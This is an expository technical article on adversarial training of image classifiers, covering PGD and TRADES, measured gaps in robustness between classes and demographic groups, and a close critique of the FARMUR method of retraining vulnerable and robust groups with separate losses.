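# Adversarial retraining with different loss functions for vulnerable and robust groups

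## Adversarial training and its uneven protection of groups

Adversarial training is a way of training a classifier so that it keeps giving the right answer when someone has altered the input on purpose. On average it works. But a network that withstands attack well on pictures of cars may withstand it badly on pictures of cats, and a face-identification system could in the same way protect one ethnic community less than another. One family of remedies sorts such groups into vulnerable and robust ones and then retrains the network with a different loss function for each kind. (A loss function turns the model's mistakes into a number, which training tries to make small.)

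### Adversarial examples and the PGD attack

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model misclassifies it. *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) gives the usual formal definition. If a model f classifies an image x correctly, then x + δ is an adversarial example when f(x + δ) differs from f(x) and the size of the change δ is at most a small constant ε.

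That constant is the attack radius, the largest change the attacker may make. Most experiments measure the size of δ by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radius is 8 on the 0–255 scale of pixel values. Some experiments instead use the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line distance computed over all pixels.

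To find an adversarial example, an attacker who knows the network's weights can compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, and then push every pixel in the direction that raises it. Doing this once, with a step as long as the whole radius, is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

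Here L is the loss, θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which resets any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest value within that limit. The attack usually starts from a random point within this limit.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies only on gradients. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images, and the runs ended at different points with very similar losses. This experimental evidence does not prove that no worse input exists.

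### Training as a minimisation over a maximisation

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as two problems, one nested in the other:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change to each image that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. In practice, the program runs PGD against the current network on a small batch of images, updates the weights using the attacked versions, and repeats the process with the next batch. Each batch needs a new attack because the network has changed. These extra attack steps typically make adversarial training more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

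In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training with radius 8 lowered a wide network's accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 test images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network was 56.1% accurate against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% against PGD with twenty. Robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used, and it is only an upper bound, because a better attack may find more errors.

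The symbol 𝔼 in the formula denotes an average over the whole training set. The objective does not refer to classes or any other grouping, so a gain on easy images counts as much as a gain on hard ones.

### The TRADES objective

The formula of Mądry and colleagues trains on attacked images only. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wanted a dial between accuracy on unmodified images and resistance to attack. They began by splitting the error a model makes under attack into two parts. Some inputs the model gets wrong even without an attack. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the decision boundary (the border in the space of inputs where the predicted class changes) that an attacker can carry them across it within the radius. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part. In the notation that later papers mostly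 use:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

L(f(x), y) is the clean loss, the ordinary classification loss on unmodified inputs, which rewards correct answers. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the model's predicted probabilities shift when an attacker replaces x with the worst permitted x′. Keeping this shift small pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The penalty does not depend on the correct label, so a model that gave every image the same output would reduce it to zero.

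The robustness weight β (1/λ in Zhang and colleagues' notation) sets how much the penalty counts relative to the clean loss. At β = 0 the objective is ordinary training. Their paper illustrates the two extremes with a toy problem in which inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1 and the correct label alternates between stretches of length ε, so every point is within ε of the other label. A classifier that matches the labels exactly makes no errors on unmodified inputs but misclassifies all of them under attack. One that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, attacked or not. The TRADES solution tends to the first classifier as β approaches zero and to the second as β grows without limit.

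In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lifted robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 44.7%, while accuracy on unmodified images fell from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising β from 1 to 5 added only six more points of robust accuracy (to 50.6%) and lowered accuracy on unmodified images by over five points (to 81.7%). On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered accuracy on unmodified images by a quarter of a point. The accuracy lost in gaining robustness therefore depends on how hard the images are. This matters for classes too, because the classes within one dataset also differ in difficulty.

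### Three ways to score a model

A group is any part of the data that shares a class label or an attribute such as race. Suppose we test two hypothetical models on 1,000 images from each of three groups, first on the original images and then on the same images perturbed by PGD.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, unmodified images | 95% | 85% | 75% | 85% |
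| Model 1, under PGD | 70% | 50% | 15% | 45% |
| Model 2, unmodified images | 90% | 82% | 74% | 82% |
| Model 2, under PGD | 55% | 48% | 32% | 45% |

Clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly, is 85% for Model 1 and 82% for Model 2. Average robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under the attack, is 45% for both. Worst-group robustness, the lowest robust accuracy of any group, is 15% for Model 1 and 32% for Model 2. Someone who looked only at clean accuracy and average robust accuracy would choose Model 1, which gives members of group C less than half the protection that Model 2 does.

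Group C is a vulnerable group in both models because its robust accuracy is below the model's overall robust accuracy. Groups A and B are robust groups. Average robust accuracy also depends on the sizes of the groups. If the test set held only 100 images from group C, Model 1's average would rise from 45% to 58%, even though the model would be no more robust on any image.

### How researchers found the gaps

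Researchers had long reported robustness as a single average. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, broke it down by class because an attacker can target the weakest one. If that class is "human" in a self-driving car's vision system, a good average is not reassuring. They fixed their protocol before running the main experiments, which makes it less likely that they picked cases to suit their claim.

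Benz and colleagues found gaps in accuracy between classes in normally trained networks, and usually wider ones in adversarially trained networks, although every class had the same number of training images. The pattern barely depended on the network's architecture. The cosine similarity between the class-by-class profiles of different architectures, where 1 means an identical pattern, was always above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. It was lower (0.64) for two small networks on MNIST. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay had very little effect. Benz and colleagues concluded that the gaps come mostly from the data, because some classes, such as cats and dogs, look alike.

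Later papers most often cite the figures from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*. They trained a mid-sized network (PreAct-ResNet18) on CIFAR-10 against PGD with radius 8. The network reached 93% clean accuracy and 67% robust accuracy on "automobile", but only 65% and 17% on "cat". The ten classes are equal in size, so a shortage of cat pictures cannot explain the difference.

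Their breakdown for four classes shows the drawbacks and benefits of adversarial training side by side. Some of its figures differ from the main results above by about a percentage point. Their reported errors are converted to accuracies here.

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
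| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Automobile | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

With ordinary training, robust accuracy was zero for every class. Adversarial training raised it by almost 66 points for "automobile" and lowered that class's clean accuracy by about four points. For "cat", robust accuracy rose by 17.3 points but clean accuracy fell by 23.5, a net loss if the two are weighted equally.

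Xu and colleagues describe the differences between classes under ordinary training as negligible, which seems to contradict Benz and colleagues, but the disagreement is mostly about wording. In the table, the clean accuracies of "cat" and "automobile" are already 9.5 points apart after ordinary training, and adversarial training triples that gap. An ordinarily trained network has no gap in robustness because it protects no class against adversarial attacks.

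Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) extended the finding to six datasets in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*. The most and least robust classes were about 6 points apart on MNIST, where overall robustness exceeds 95%. This gap reached 40 to 50 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (photographs) and SVHN (house numbers), and up to 80 on ImageNet. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they plotted only twelve randomly drawn classes, so the full range could be wider.

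They then tested four defences on CIFAR-10, including PGD training and TRADES, against five attacks, two of which need no access to the network's weights. "Automobile" was the most robust class and "cat" the least in all twenty combinations. This is the strongest reason to think that the ranking comes from the images rather than from one method. The gap between the two classes was less consistent. Under the PGD attack, TRADES had a higher average robust accuracy than PGD training (56.3% against 52.1%), but "automobile" gained nine points and "cat" four. MART, a later defence, had a still higher average of 58.2% and a narrower gap than either, so average robustness can improve without the weakest class falling further behind.

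The measured gap in robustness between groups also depends on the attack. When Tian and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD against the PGD-trained network, accuracy fell by 16 points on "cat" and by fewer than 10 on "automobile". Testing with a weak attack therefore tends to underestimate the gap.

### Confirmation since 2025

Newer networks and training methods have not closed the gap between classes. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as a baseline, with the same degree of label smoothing for every class. Its average robust accuracy was 52.1%, but the figures for the two hardest classes were 24.2% and 30.9%. They chose which version of the network to keep partly by its worst-class robustness, which should have raised these low figures.

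Adversarial training has a milder effect on class disparities on ImageNet. Amerehi and Healy fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with and without adversarial training and computed the standard deviation of the error across classes. Adversarial training raised it from 15.65 to 17.78 points on unmodified images. Under a 40-step PGD attack it rose from 4.71 to 15.77, partly because the ordinary network failed on 94% of attacked images, which left little room for its error to vary between classes.

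In the broadest recent survey, *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) scored 22 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Among the 17 CIFAR-10 models, "cat" had the lowest score in 13 and "dog" in the other four; "automobile" had the highest in ten. The score uses the model's confidence margin to calculate a guaranteed minimum distance to the decision boundary. It does not measure accuracy under attack, so it cannot be compared directly with the percentages above.

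Shah and colleagues also report that models with higher overall scores have larger gaps between their best and worst class. This is true of the absolute gap, but their Gini coefficients, which measure inequality relative to the average, are lower for the stronger models. The coefficient is 0.105 for the highest-scoring CIFAR-10 model and between 0.19 and 0.33 for the five lowest. The weakest class in the top model also scored far above the weakest class in the bottom ones.

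Nearly all of this evidence concerns class labels. For demographic groups, researchers often ask instead who receives the favourable decision. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) points out that adversarial training can make a classifier harder to fool without changing the disparity between protected groups that already exists on unmodified data. However, in its experiments, PGD training removed more than 85% of the extra disparity that attacks had caused.

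### A separate objective for each kind of group

Standard adversarial training and TRADES each apply the same loss formula to every image, and TRADES also uses a single value of β. They treat "automobile" and "cat" alike, although the network already resists most attacks on automobiles and hardly any on cats. An alternative is to train the network adversarially first, measure how robust each group has become, and then continue training with two objectives. Vulnerable groups keep a loss that penalises changes under attack, while robust groups switch to the clean loss in the hope of regaining clean accuracy by giving up robustness they can spare. The clearest example of this design is FARMUR (2023), which calls the clean loss the natural loss.

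## Measuring each group's robustness and splitting the data

In *FARMUR*, Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab choose each group's loss function according to whether the group's measured robustness is below average. They compute robustness from distances to the decision boundary rather than from accuracy under attack, because robust accuracy changes with the choice of attack, while the boundary's position depends only on the classifier.

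The method starts by partitioning the dataset so that every image belongs to exactly one group, which the FARMUR paper calls a sub-partition. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the groups are the classes. On UTKFace, a collection of about 20,000 face photographs, the groups are races but the network predicts a person's age range, so the loss function used for an image depends on an attribute the network isn't trained to predict.

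### From distances to a group score

Let d(x) be the distance to the boundary for image x, the size of the smallest change that alters the model's prediction. For a group P and a threshold τ, Mousavi and colleagues take the share of the group that the model f classifies correctly and that lies farther than τ from the boundary:

$$I_P(\tau) = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in P : f(x)=y,\; d(x)>\tau\}|}{|P|}$$

At τ = 0 this share is simply the group's clean accuracy. As τ grows the curve steps down, losing one image each time τ passes that image's distance. The curve of a well-protected group stays high for longer. To compare groups without having to choose a τ, the method uses the area under the whole curve:

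$$\mathrm{Rob}(P) = \int_0^\infty I_P(\tau)\,d\tau$$

This area has a simpler meaning. A single correctly classified image counts towards the curve from τ = 0 until τ reaches d(x), and not after, so it contributes an area of d(x). A misclassified image never counts and contributes nothing. Averaging over the group gives

$$\mathrm{Rob}(P) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P,\; f(x)=y} d(x)$$

which is the mean distance to the boundary with every misclassified image entered as zero. Take four images, three of them correct at distances 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and one error. The curve stands at 3/4 up to 0.2, at 2/4 up to 0.5 and at 1/4 up to 0.9. The area is 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.4, the same as (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 0) / 4.

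The score therefore mixes two weaknesses, closeness to the decision boundary and misclassification. A group scores 0.4 if all its images lie at distance 0.4, but also if the model misclassifies half of them and the other half lie at 0.8. Low-scoring groups are given a loss that penalises changes under attack. This suits the group whose images lie close to the boundary, but it is less clear that it suits the group with many misclassified images.

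### The below-average rule

For the robustness of the whole model, Mousavi and colleagues average the groups' curves and take the area under the result. The area under an average of curves is the average of their areas, so with n groups

$$\mathrm{Rob}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Rob}(P_i)$$

A group is vulnerable if Rob(P) < Rob(f), and robust otherwise. The algorithm assigns these labels once, before retraining starts.

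Unless all the scores are equal, at least one lies below the mean and at least one above it, so the rule always finds at least one vulnerable group and one robust group. It sets no minimum gap between them and doesn't account for sampling error in the scores. Outliers also affect how many groups fall on each side of the mean. Scores of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.2 give one vulnerable group, while 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5 give three.

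If all groups had the same robustness score, they would all count as robust under the written definition and move to the clean loss, so the method would stop defending a network once it became fair. The published algorithm instead puts a group in the robust set only if its score is strictly above the mean, which leaves a group whose score equals the mean in neither set. The discrepancy hardly matters in practice because measured distances almost never tie.

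The mean over groups ignores their sizes. Suppose three groups have 900, 50 and 50 images and score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. The mean over groups is 0.63, so the group scoring 0.7 counts as robust, but it would count as vulnerable under the mean over images, which is 0.86. Ignoring size keeps one large group from determining the cut-off alone, but it also means a score estimated from a handful of images can move the cut-off for every group.

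### Estimating the distance with DeepFool

All of this presupposes that someone can compute d(x). For a linear classifier it is easy. Such a model gives each class a score f, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the border between the predicted class k and a rival class l is flat. The distance from x to that border is

$$d_l(x) = \frac{|f_l(x)-f_k(x)|}{\|w_l-w_k\|_2}$$

where w stands for the vector of weights behind each score. The distance to the boundary is the smallest of these values over all rival classes.

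The corresponding formula in the FARMUR paper divides by the squared norm, ‖w_l − w_k‖², which cannot be right. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten changes no prediction and moves no border, but it would shrink the distance given by this formula to a tenth. The formula can also pick the wrong class as nearest. If one class has a score difference of 10 and a norm of 5, its border is 2 away; if another has a score difference of 30 and a norm of 10, its border is 3 away. The squared version gives 0.4 and 0.3, so the farther class appears nearer. The squared norm is correct in a neighbouring formula, the one for the change to make to the image, because that formula multiplies by the vector w_l − w_k again, and the error probably comes from there. It concerns linear classifiers only. For networks, Mousavi and colleagues use the lengths of actual changes to the image, so their results need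 not be affected.

A network's decision boundary is curved, and no formula gives an image's distance to it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approximates this distance in repeated steps. Each step replaces the network with a linear model that has the same scores and slopes at the current image, then moves the image to the nearest of that model's flat boundaries. The steps repeat until the network's prediction changes. DeepFool lengthens the total change by 2% so that the image crosses the boundary rather than just touching it. The length of that change is the estimated distance.

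Because the altered image gets a different label, the true distance cannot be larger than DeepFool's estimate, but it can be smaller. The algorithm moves toward the nearest border at every round and may miss a shorter route, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give no guarantee that it finds the smallest change. Their experiments suggest that it comes fairly close. On a CIFAR-10 network, the average change DeepFool needed was 2.3% of the image's norm, compared with 2.4% for an older optimisation method and 12% for the fast gradient sign method with a single step size for all images. The older method took over 50 seconds per image, while DeepFool took about one. The networks in these experiments had ordinary training, whereas FARMUR applies DeepFool to adversarially trained ones.

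An inaccurate estimate of robustness can change a conclusion. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained one network on fast-gradient examples and tracked its robustness with both the fast-gradient method and DeepFool. The fast-gradient estimates exaggerated the effect of the retraining and did not show a loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first pass through the data.

FARMUR differs from DeepFool in one respect: Mousavi and colleagues average the size of the change in the last two rounds, just before the label flips and just after. This is meant to estimate the distance to the boundary more closely, but the average is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. If each figure is the total change made so far, an image whose label flips in the first round has a "before" change of zero, so its estimated distance is half of what DeepFool would report. Groups for which the network is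 nearly linear would then look more vulnerable than they are.

The measurement is also slow. On one workstation graphics card, labelling the UTKFace groups took about six hours, longer than the four hours of retraining that followed.

### How robust accuracy relates to the curve

Robust accuracy and the FARMUR score are closer relatives than they first appear. If an attack always found the worst permitted change, a group's robust accuracy at attack radius ε would be the height of its curve at τ = ε, provided both used the same norm. Clean accuracy is the height at zero. The FARMUR score takes in the whole curve, including distances far beyond any radius an attacker is allowed, and this can reverse a ranking. Here are two hypothetical groups of four correctly classified images each:

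| | Distances | FARMUR score | Robust accuracy at radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 2.1 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Group B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |

The mean score is 0.55, so FARMUR labels group B vulnerable and keeps defending it. Group A switches to the clean loss, even though an attacker can fool the model on three out of four of its images. Real groups are unlikely to differ this much, but the definition allows it. Anyone who cares about a particular attack radius should check the curve's height there before trusting the labels.

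FARMUR measures distance in the ℓ2 norm, whereas the usual CIFAR-10 attack has an ℓ∞ limit. Using the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool would make the two easier to compare.

The definition of robustness doesn't depend on any attack, but the calculation does, because it uses DeepFool, which is itself an attack. If DeepFool searches less well around some groups than others, it will overstate their robustness, and the labels will reflect that error. A weak attack similarly hid part of the gap between classes in the tests of Tian and colleagues.

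Franco, Oneto and Anguita, in *Mitigating Robustness Bias*, compare two groups without using distances. They calculate each group's average loss on the worst permitted version of each input, and call the absolute difference between the two averages the robustness bias. If no changes are permitted, this becomes an ordinary fairness measure, such as the difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. Like robust accuracy, the measure applies to only one set of permitted changes, but that set can match the threat a system actually faces.

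### Robustness bias

*Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) introduced the curve I_P(τ) before FARMUR used it, to show that two classifiers with identical accuracy can treat groups differently. In the paper's drawing, both classifiers get every point right. An attacker with a given budget can flip 70% of the round points and 30% of the crosses with one classifier, but only 30% of each with the other, whose boundary runs at a different angle. Fairness measures based only on predictions are the same for both classifiers.

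For a group P and a threshold τ, Nanda and colleagues calculate the share of P's correctly classified images that are farther than τ from the decision boundary. They define robustness bias as the absolute difference between this share and the same share for all images outside P. This measure excludes misclassified images, whereas FARMUR counts them as zeros. To avoid choosing τ, they also plot each share against τ and compute σ(P), the area under P's curve minus the area under the curve for the rest of the data, divided by the latter area. A negative value means the group is less robust than the rest of the data. σ(P) describes one group at a time, while FARMUR also provides a single number for the unfairness of the whole network.

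Nanda and colleagues say that counting the points beyond τ is better suited to attacks and noise than the measure earlier work equalised across groups, the average distance to the boundary. The area under the curve is also an average distance, as the calculation above shows. Both σ and the FARMUR score integrate over all thresholds, so they lack the advantage that Nanda and colleagues claim for the share at a fixed threshold.

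Nanda and colleagues' tests are directly relevant to whether FARMUR's labels are reliable. A group's score is below the mean of all groups exactly when it is below the mean of the other groups, so the sign of σ gives the FARMUR label if "the rest" is averaged group by group. For 151 groups from five datasets, they compared the sign based on exact distances, which they could compute for a logistic regression, with the sign based on estimates. The DeepFool attack and Carlini and Wagner's attack each matched the exact sign for 125 groups (83%). Randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the input many times and derives a guaranteed lower bound on the distance, matched it for 101 groups (67%).

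DeepFool should be exact on logistic regression, apart from its 2% overshoot, because the model is linear. The disagreement, which at face value means that DeepFool would mislabel one group in six, is therefore puzzling and may have a cause other than poor distance estimates. On five image networks, where no exact answer exists, the two attacks agreed on 708 of 755 signs (94%). This is reassuring about consistency, but both attacks give upper bounds and could err in the same direction.

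More than 80% of the signs were also the same after the first pass through the training data as at the end, partly because the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet and retained some biases from it. All of these networks were trained ordinarily, so the result does not show how stable the labels are once adversarial retraining begins.

### The GF-Score

The GF-Score of 2026 underestimates distance, whereas DeepFool overestimates it. Shah and colleagues subtract the model's confidence in the strongest rival class from its confidence in the correct class. They replace negative results with zero, then multiply by √(π/2), about 1.25. If the assumptions of the underlying method hold, this is a guaranteed lower bound on the ℓ2 change needed to alter the prediction. A class's score is the mean over its images.

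This measure closely resembles FARMUR, except that it bounds a mean distance instead of computing one. Both count errors as zero. No image can score more than 1.25, so a few remote images cannot dominate a class as they did in group A above. The overall score weights classes by their number of images, whereas FARMUR weights them equally, but the two weightings are equivalent on a balanced test set. The computation needs only forward passes through the network, with no attack or gradients, so it takes far less computation than running DeepFool on every image.

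The drawback is a looser connection to the decision boundary. Confidence can be badly calibrated, and a low bound does not show that an attack would succeed. The class "viaduct" scored 0.000 on two of the five ImageNet models, which means there is practically no guarantee for pictures of viaducts, though some may still resist attack. The method also uses images from a generative model, so the guarantee depends on how closely they match real ones.

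Shah and colleagues can rescale the confidences with a "temperature". They choose the temperature that brings the ranking of models by score closest to their ranking by clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unmodified images. On 17 CIFAR-10 models, this raised the rank correlation with robust accuracy from 0.66 to 0.87. The procedure assumes that, among similarly trained models, the more robust ones also have higher clean accuracy. In the TRADES experiments of Zhang and colleagues, robustness and clean accuracy moved in opposite directions. The class-by-class scores don't depend on this step because they use the unadjusted confidences, but the unadjusted version has the weaker correlation with robust accuracy.

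An explicit margin of error is useful here. With 1,000 images in each of ten classes, there is a 95% probability that all ten scores are within 0.069 of their true values, which puts the measured gap between the best and worst class within about 0.14 of the true gap. The most even of the CIFAR-10 models had a measured gap of 0.11, so the bound cannot rule out that its classes are equal. The bound is cautious, and the actual errors are probably smaller. FARMUR's rule would split those classes into vulnerable and robust regardless.

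### Disparity as a single number

Several measures can summarise the differences between group scores. FARMUR uses their variance, written V_f, where a lower value means more fairness. Shah and colleagues report the gap between the best and worst scores, as well as the worst score itself. Another option, common in statistics, is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

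These measures respond differently when robustness rises everywhere. Suppose a network has two groups with scores 0.4 and 0.6, and another training method doubles every distance:

| Measure | Scores 0.4 and 0.6 | Scores 0.8 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Largest gap | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Worst group | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation / mean | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both groups are twice as far from the boundary as before, and the ratio between their distances is unchanged, yet by FARMUR's measure, the variance, the network has become four times less fair. Multiplying all scores by c multiplies their variance by c², while the standard deviation and the mean are both multiplied by c, so their ratio stays the same. For the same reason, expressing pixel values on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 would multiply the variance by 65,025 without changing the network.

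Adversarial training is designed to increase these distances, so it tends to raise the variance even if it favours no group. Mousavi and colleagues found that the variance rose on every dataset they tried, and some of that increase must come from the larger distances alone. The coefficient of variation is therefore a fairer way to compare an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, though using the variance does little harm when two networks have nearly the same mean robustness, such as one network before and after a short retraining.

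The coefficient of variation is not enough on its own, because it can fall without any group becoming more robust. If the stronger group in the table fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the variance, the gap and the coefficient would all drop to zero. Only the worst-group score, still at 0.4, would show that the weaker group had not improved. FARMUR can narrow the differences in this way because it stops training on attacked versions of the robust groups' images, which can make those groups less robust. The worst-group score is calculated from one group's images and doesn't reflect the second-worst group, so it makes sense to report it alongside a measure of spread.

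### Which groups to compare

Every score and label above depends on how the data was divided before measurement. Using exact distances on UTKFace, Nanda and colleagues found a robustness bias for the group labelled Black but none for the group labelled female, so dividing the faces by gender alone would have revealed no bias. Every image network architecture they tested showed the bias against the Black group and against people aged 40 to 60. The 15-to-25 and over-60 groups were more robust than average in some networks and less robust in others, so a partition that is informative for one model may not be for another.

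Measuring robustness across combinations of attributes can reveal differences that a single attribute hides. In *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024) attacked networks that compress a celebrity's photograph into a short code and then reconstruct it, and measured how much the attacks distorted the reconstruction. Distortion was worse for women than for men, even though the dataset contains more women, and worse for old people than for young people, who are the larger group, so group size alone does not explain vulnerability. In the basic version of the network, young women were more robust than old women, who had the highest median distortion of any subgroup. A split by gender would have put both in the same vulnerable group. The study tested only 60 images per subgroup, and its networks do not classify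 anything, so the results are a reason to examine combined groups, but the measurements do not carry over to classifiers.

Under FARMUR's rule, dividing one group can change the label of another. If three groups score 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5, their mean is 0.73 and the middle group is vulnerable. Dividing the lowest group into two halves that each score 0.5 lowers the mean to 0.675. The middle group then becomes robust and gets the clean loss, although neither its images nor the network has changed.

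Evidence from outside adversarial robustness suggests that a badly chosen partition can do harm. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) applied four standard bias-reduction methods to four datasets, changing only the definition of the groups, and trained 306 models. Their design imitates a known problem with chest X-rays, where a model diagnosed one sex better than the other. Rebalancing the data by sex had not helped. The model was relying on chest drains and ECG wires, which show that a patient is already being treated and were more common in one sex.

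In the experiments, a misleading attribute (a pacemaker, in the X-ray version) matched the correct answer in 95% of the training images for one sex and 80% for the other, and was unrelated to the answer in the test images. Models trained without correction were less accurate for one sex. Using the sexes as groups made overall performance worse than no correction in 10 of 16 experiments and made no difference in four. Groups that combined the misleading attribute with the correct answer worked much better, even for fairness between the sexes. For the two methods that reweight the data, accuracy on the worse-off sex averaged 70.5% without correction, 69.4% with the sexes as groups and 77.9% with the combined groups.

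Alloula and colleagues explain this by asking whether any weighting of the groups could make the training data resemble the test data. Giving one sex more weight leaves the misleading correlation in place, so no weighting by sex brings the two datasets closer. Weighting by attribute and answer together removes most of the difference. Across groupings, the smallest difference achievable by reweighting correlated strongly with performance on the test images. They conclude that a gap between two groups is not by itself a good reason to base the remedy on those groups.

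This work tested models on unmodified images and texts, not under adversarial attack, and the bias came from misleading correlations. Unlike FARMUR, none of the four methods gives some groups a robust loss and others a clean one. The warning therefore applies to FARMUR only by analogy, but the analogy is close enough to suggest a test. FARMUR divides UTKFace by race because robustness differs by race. If one race's photographs included more people between 40 and 60, the age range that was fragile in every network Nanda and colleagues examined, dividing the data by age might help that race more than dividing it by race.

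## Retraining with two losses: the FARMUR method and its results

In FARMUR, Mousavi and colleagues first train a network with TRADES on the whole training set for 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data). They then measure the groups, label each one vulnerable or robust, and train the same network for 20 more epochs with a different loss for each label. In these epochs, only the vulnerable groups keep the penalty for predictions that change under attack. The baseline network gets 120 epochs of TRADES, so both networks train for the same number of epochs.

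### One update, step by step

In the last 20 epochs, each weight update uses two small batches of images, one from the vulnerable groups and one from the robust groups.

The program attacks only the vulnerable batch. The TRADES attack maximises the difference between the network's predictions for the original and the altered image. At the unmodified image this difference is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and the attack has no direction to start in. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a tiny amount of random noise to the image before taking the first gradient step. In FARMUR each step changes a pixel by 0.007, and the attack radius is 0.031, about 8 on the 0–255 scale.

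The program then computes the TRADES loss on the vulnerable batch and the clean loss on the robust batch, adds them, and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FARMUR}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_{\mathrm{vul}}}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{D_{\mathrm{rob}}}\big[L(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

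D_vul and D_rob are the training images from the vulnerable and the robust groups. Both halves include the clean loss, so only the penalty differs between the two kinds of group.

Both halves act on the same weights, so training on one group can help or harm another. Sharing weights also means that the finished network can process an image without a group label. For UTKFace, the developer needs race labels during training but not when the network is in use.

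### The general objective

FARMUR is one member of a larger family of objectives, in which each group g has its own settings:

$$\min_\theta \sum_g w_g\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim g}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta_g \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon_g} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The weight w_g sets how much the group's whole loss counts, while β_g and ε_g are the group's own robustness weight and attack radius. Familiar methods correspond to particular choices:

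| Method | w_g | β_g | ε_g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | group's share of the data | 0 | no effect |
| TRADES | group's share of the data | the same for every group | the same for every group |
| FARMUR | group's share of its own side of the split | β if vulnerable, 0 if robust | the same for every vulnerable group, no effect for the others |

Setting β_g to zero removes the penalty from a group. Setting ε_g to zero would do the same, because the attacked image would match the original and the predictions could not differ. FARMUR's clean loss for robust groups is therefore equivalent to an attack of zero strength, and methods that vary attack strength by group can also use strengths between zero and the full value.

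FARMUR applies the penalty to a group either in full or not at all. If the mean score is 1.34, a group that scores 1.33 gets the full penalty and a group that scores 1.35 gets none, although the two are almost equally robust.

### Weights hidden in the sum

The FARMUR loss adds two averages, one over the vulnerable images and one over the robust ones. Read literally, this formula gives images in the smaller group more weight, a side effect that Mousavi and colleagues don't discuss. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class. Suppose four classes are vulnerable and six are robust. The vulnerable average then covers 20,000 images and the robust average 30,000, so each vulnerable image's loss is weighted by 1/20,000 and each robust image's by 1/30,000, a ratio of 1.5. In the notation of the general objective, w_g is 1/4 for each vulnerable class and 1/6 for each robust class, whereas under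 TRADES it is 1/10 for every class.

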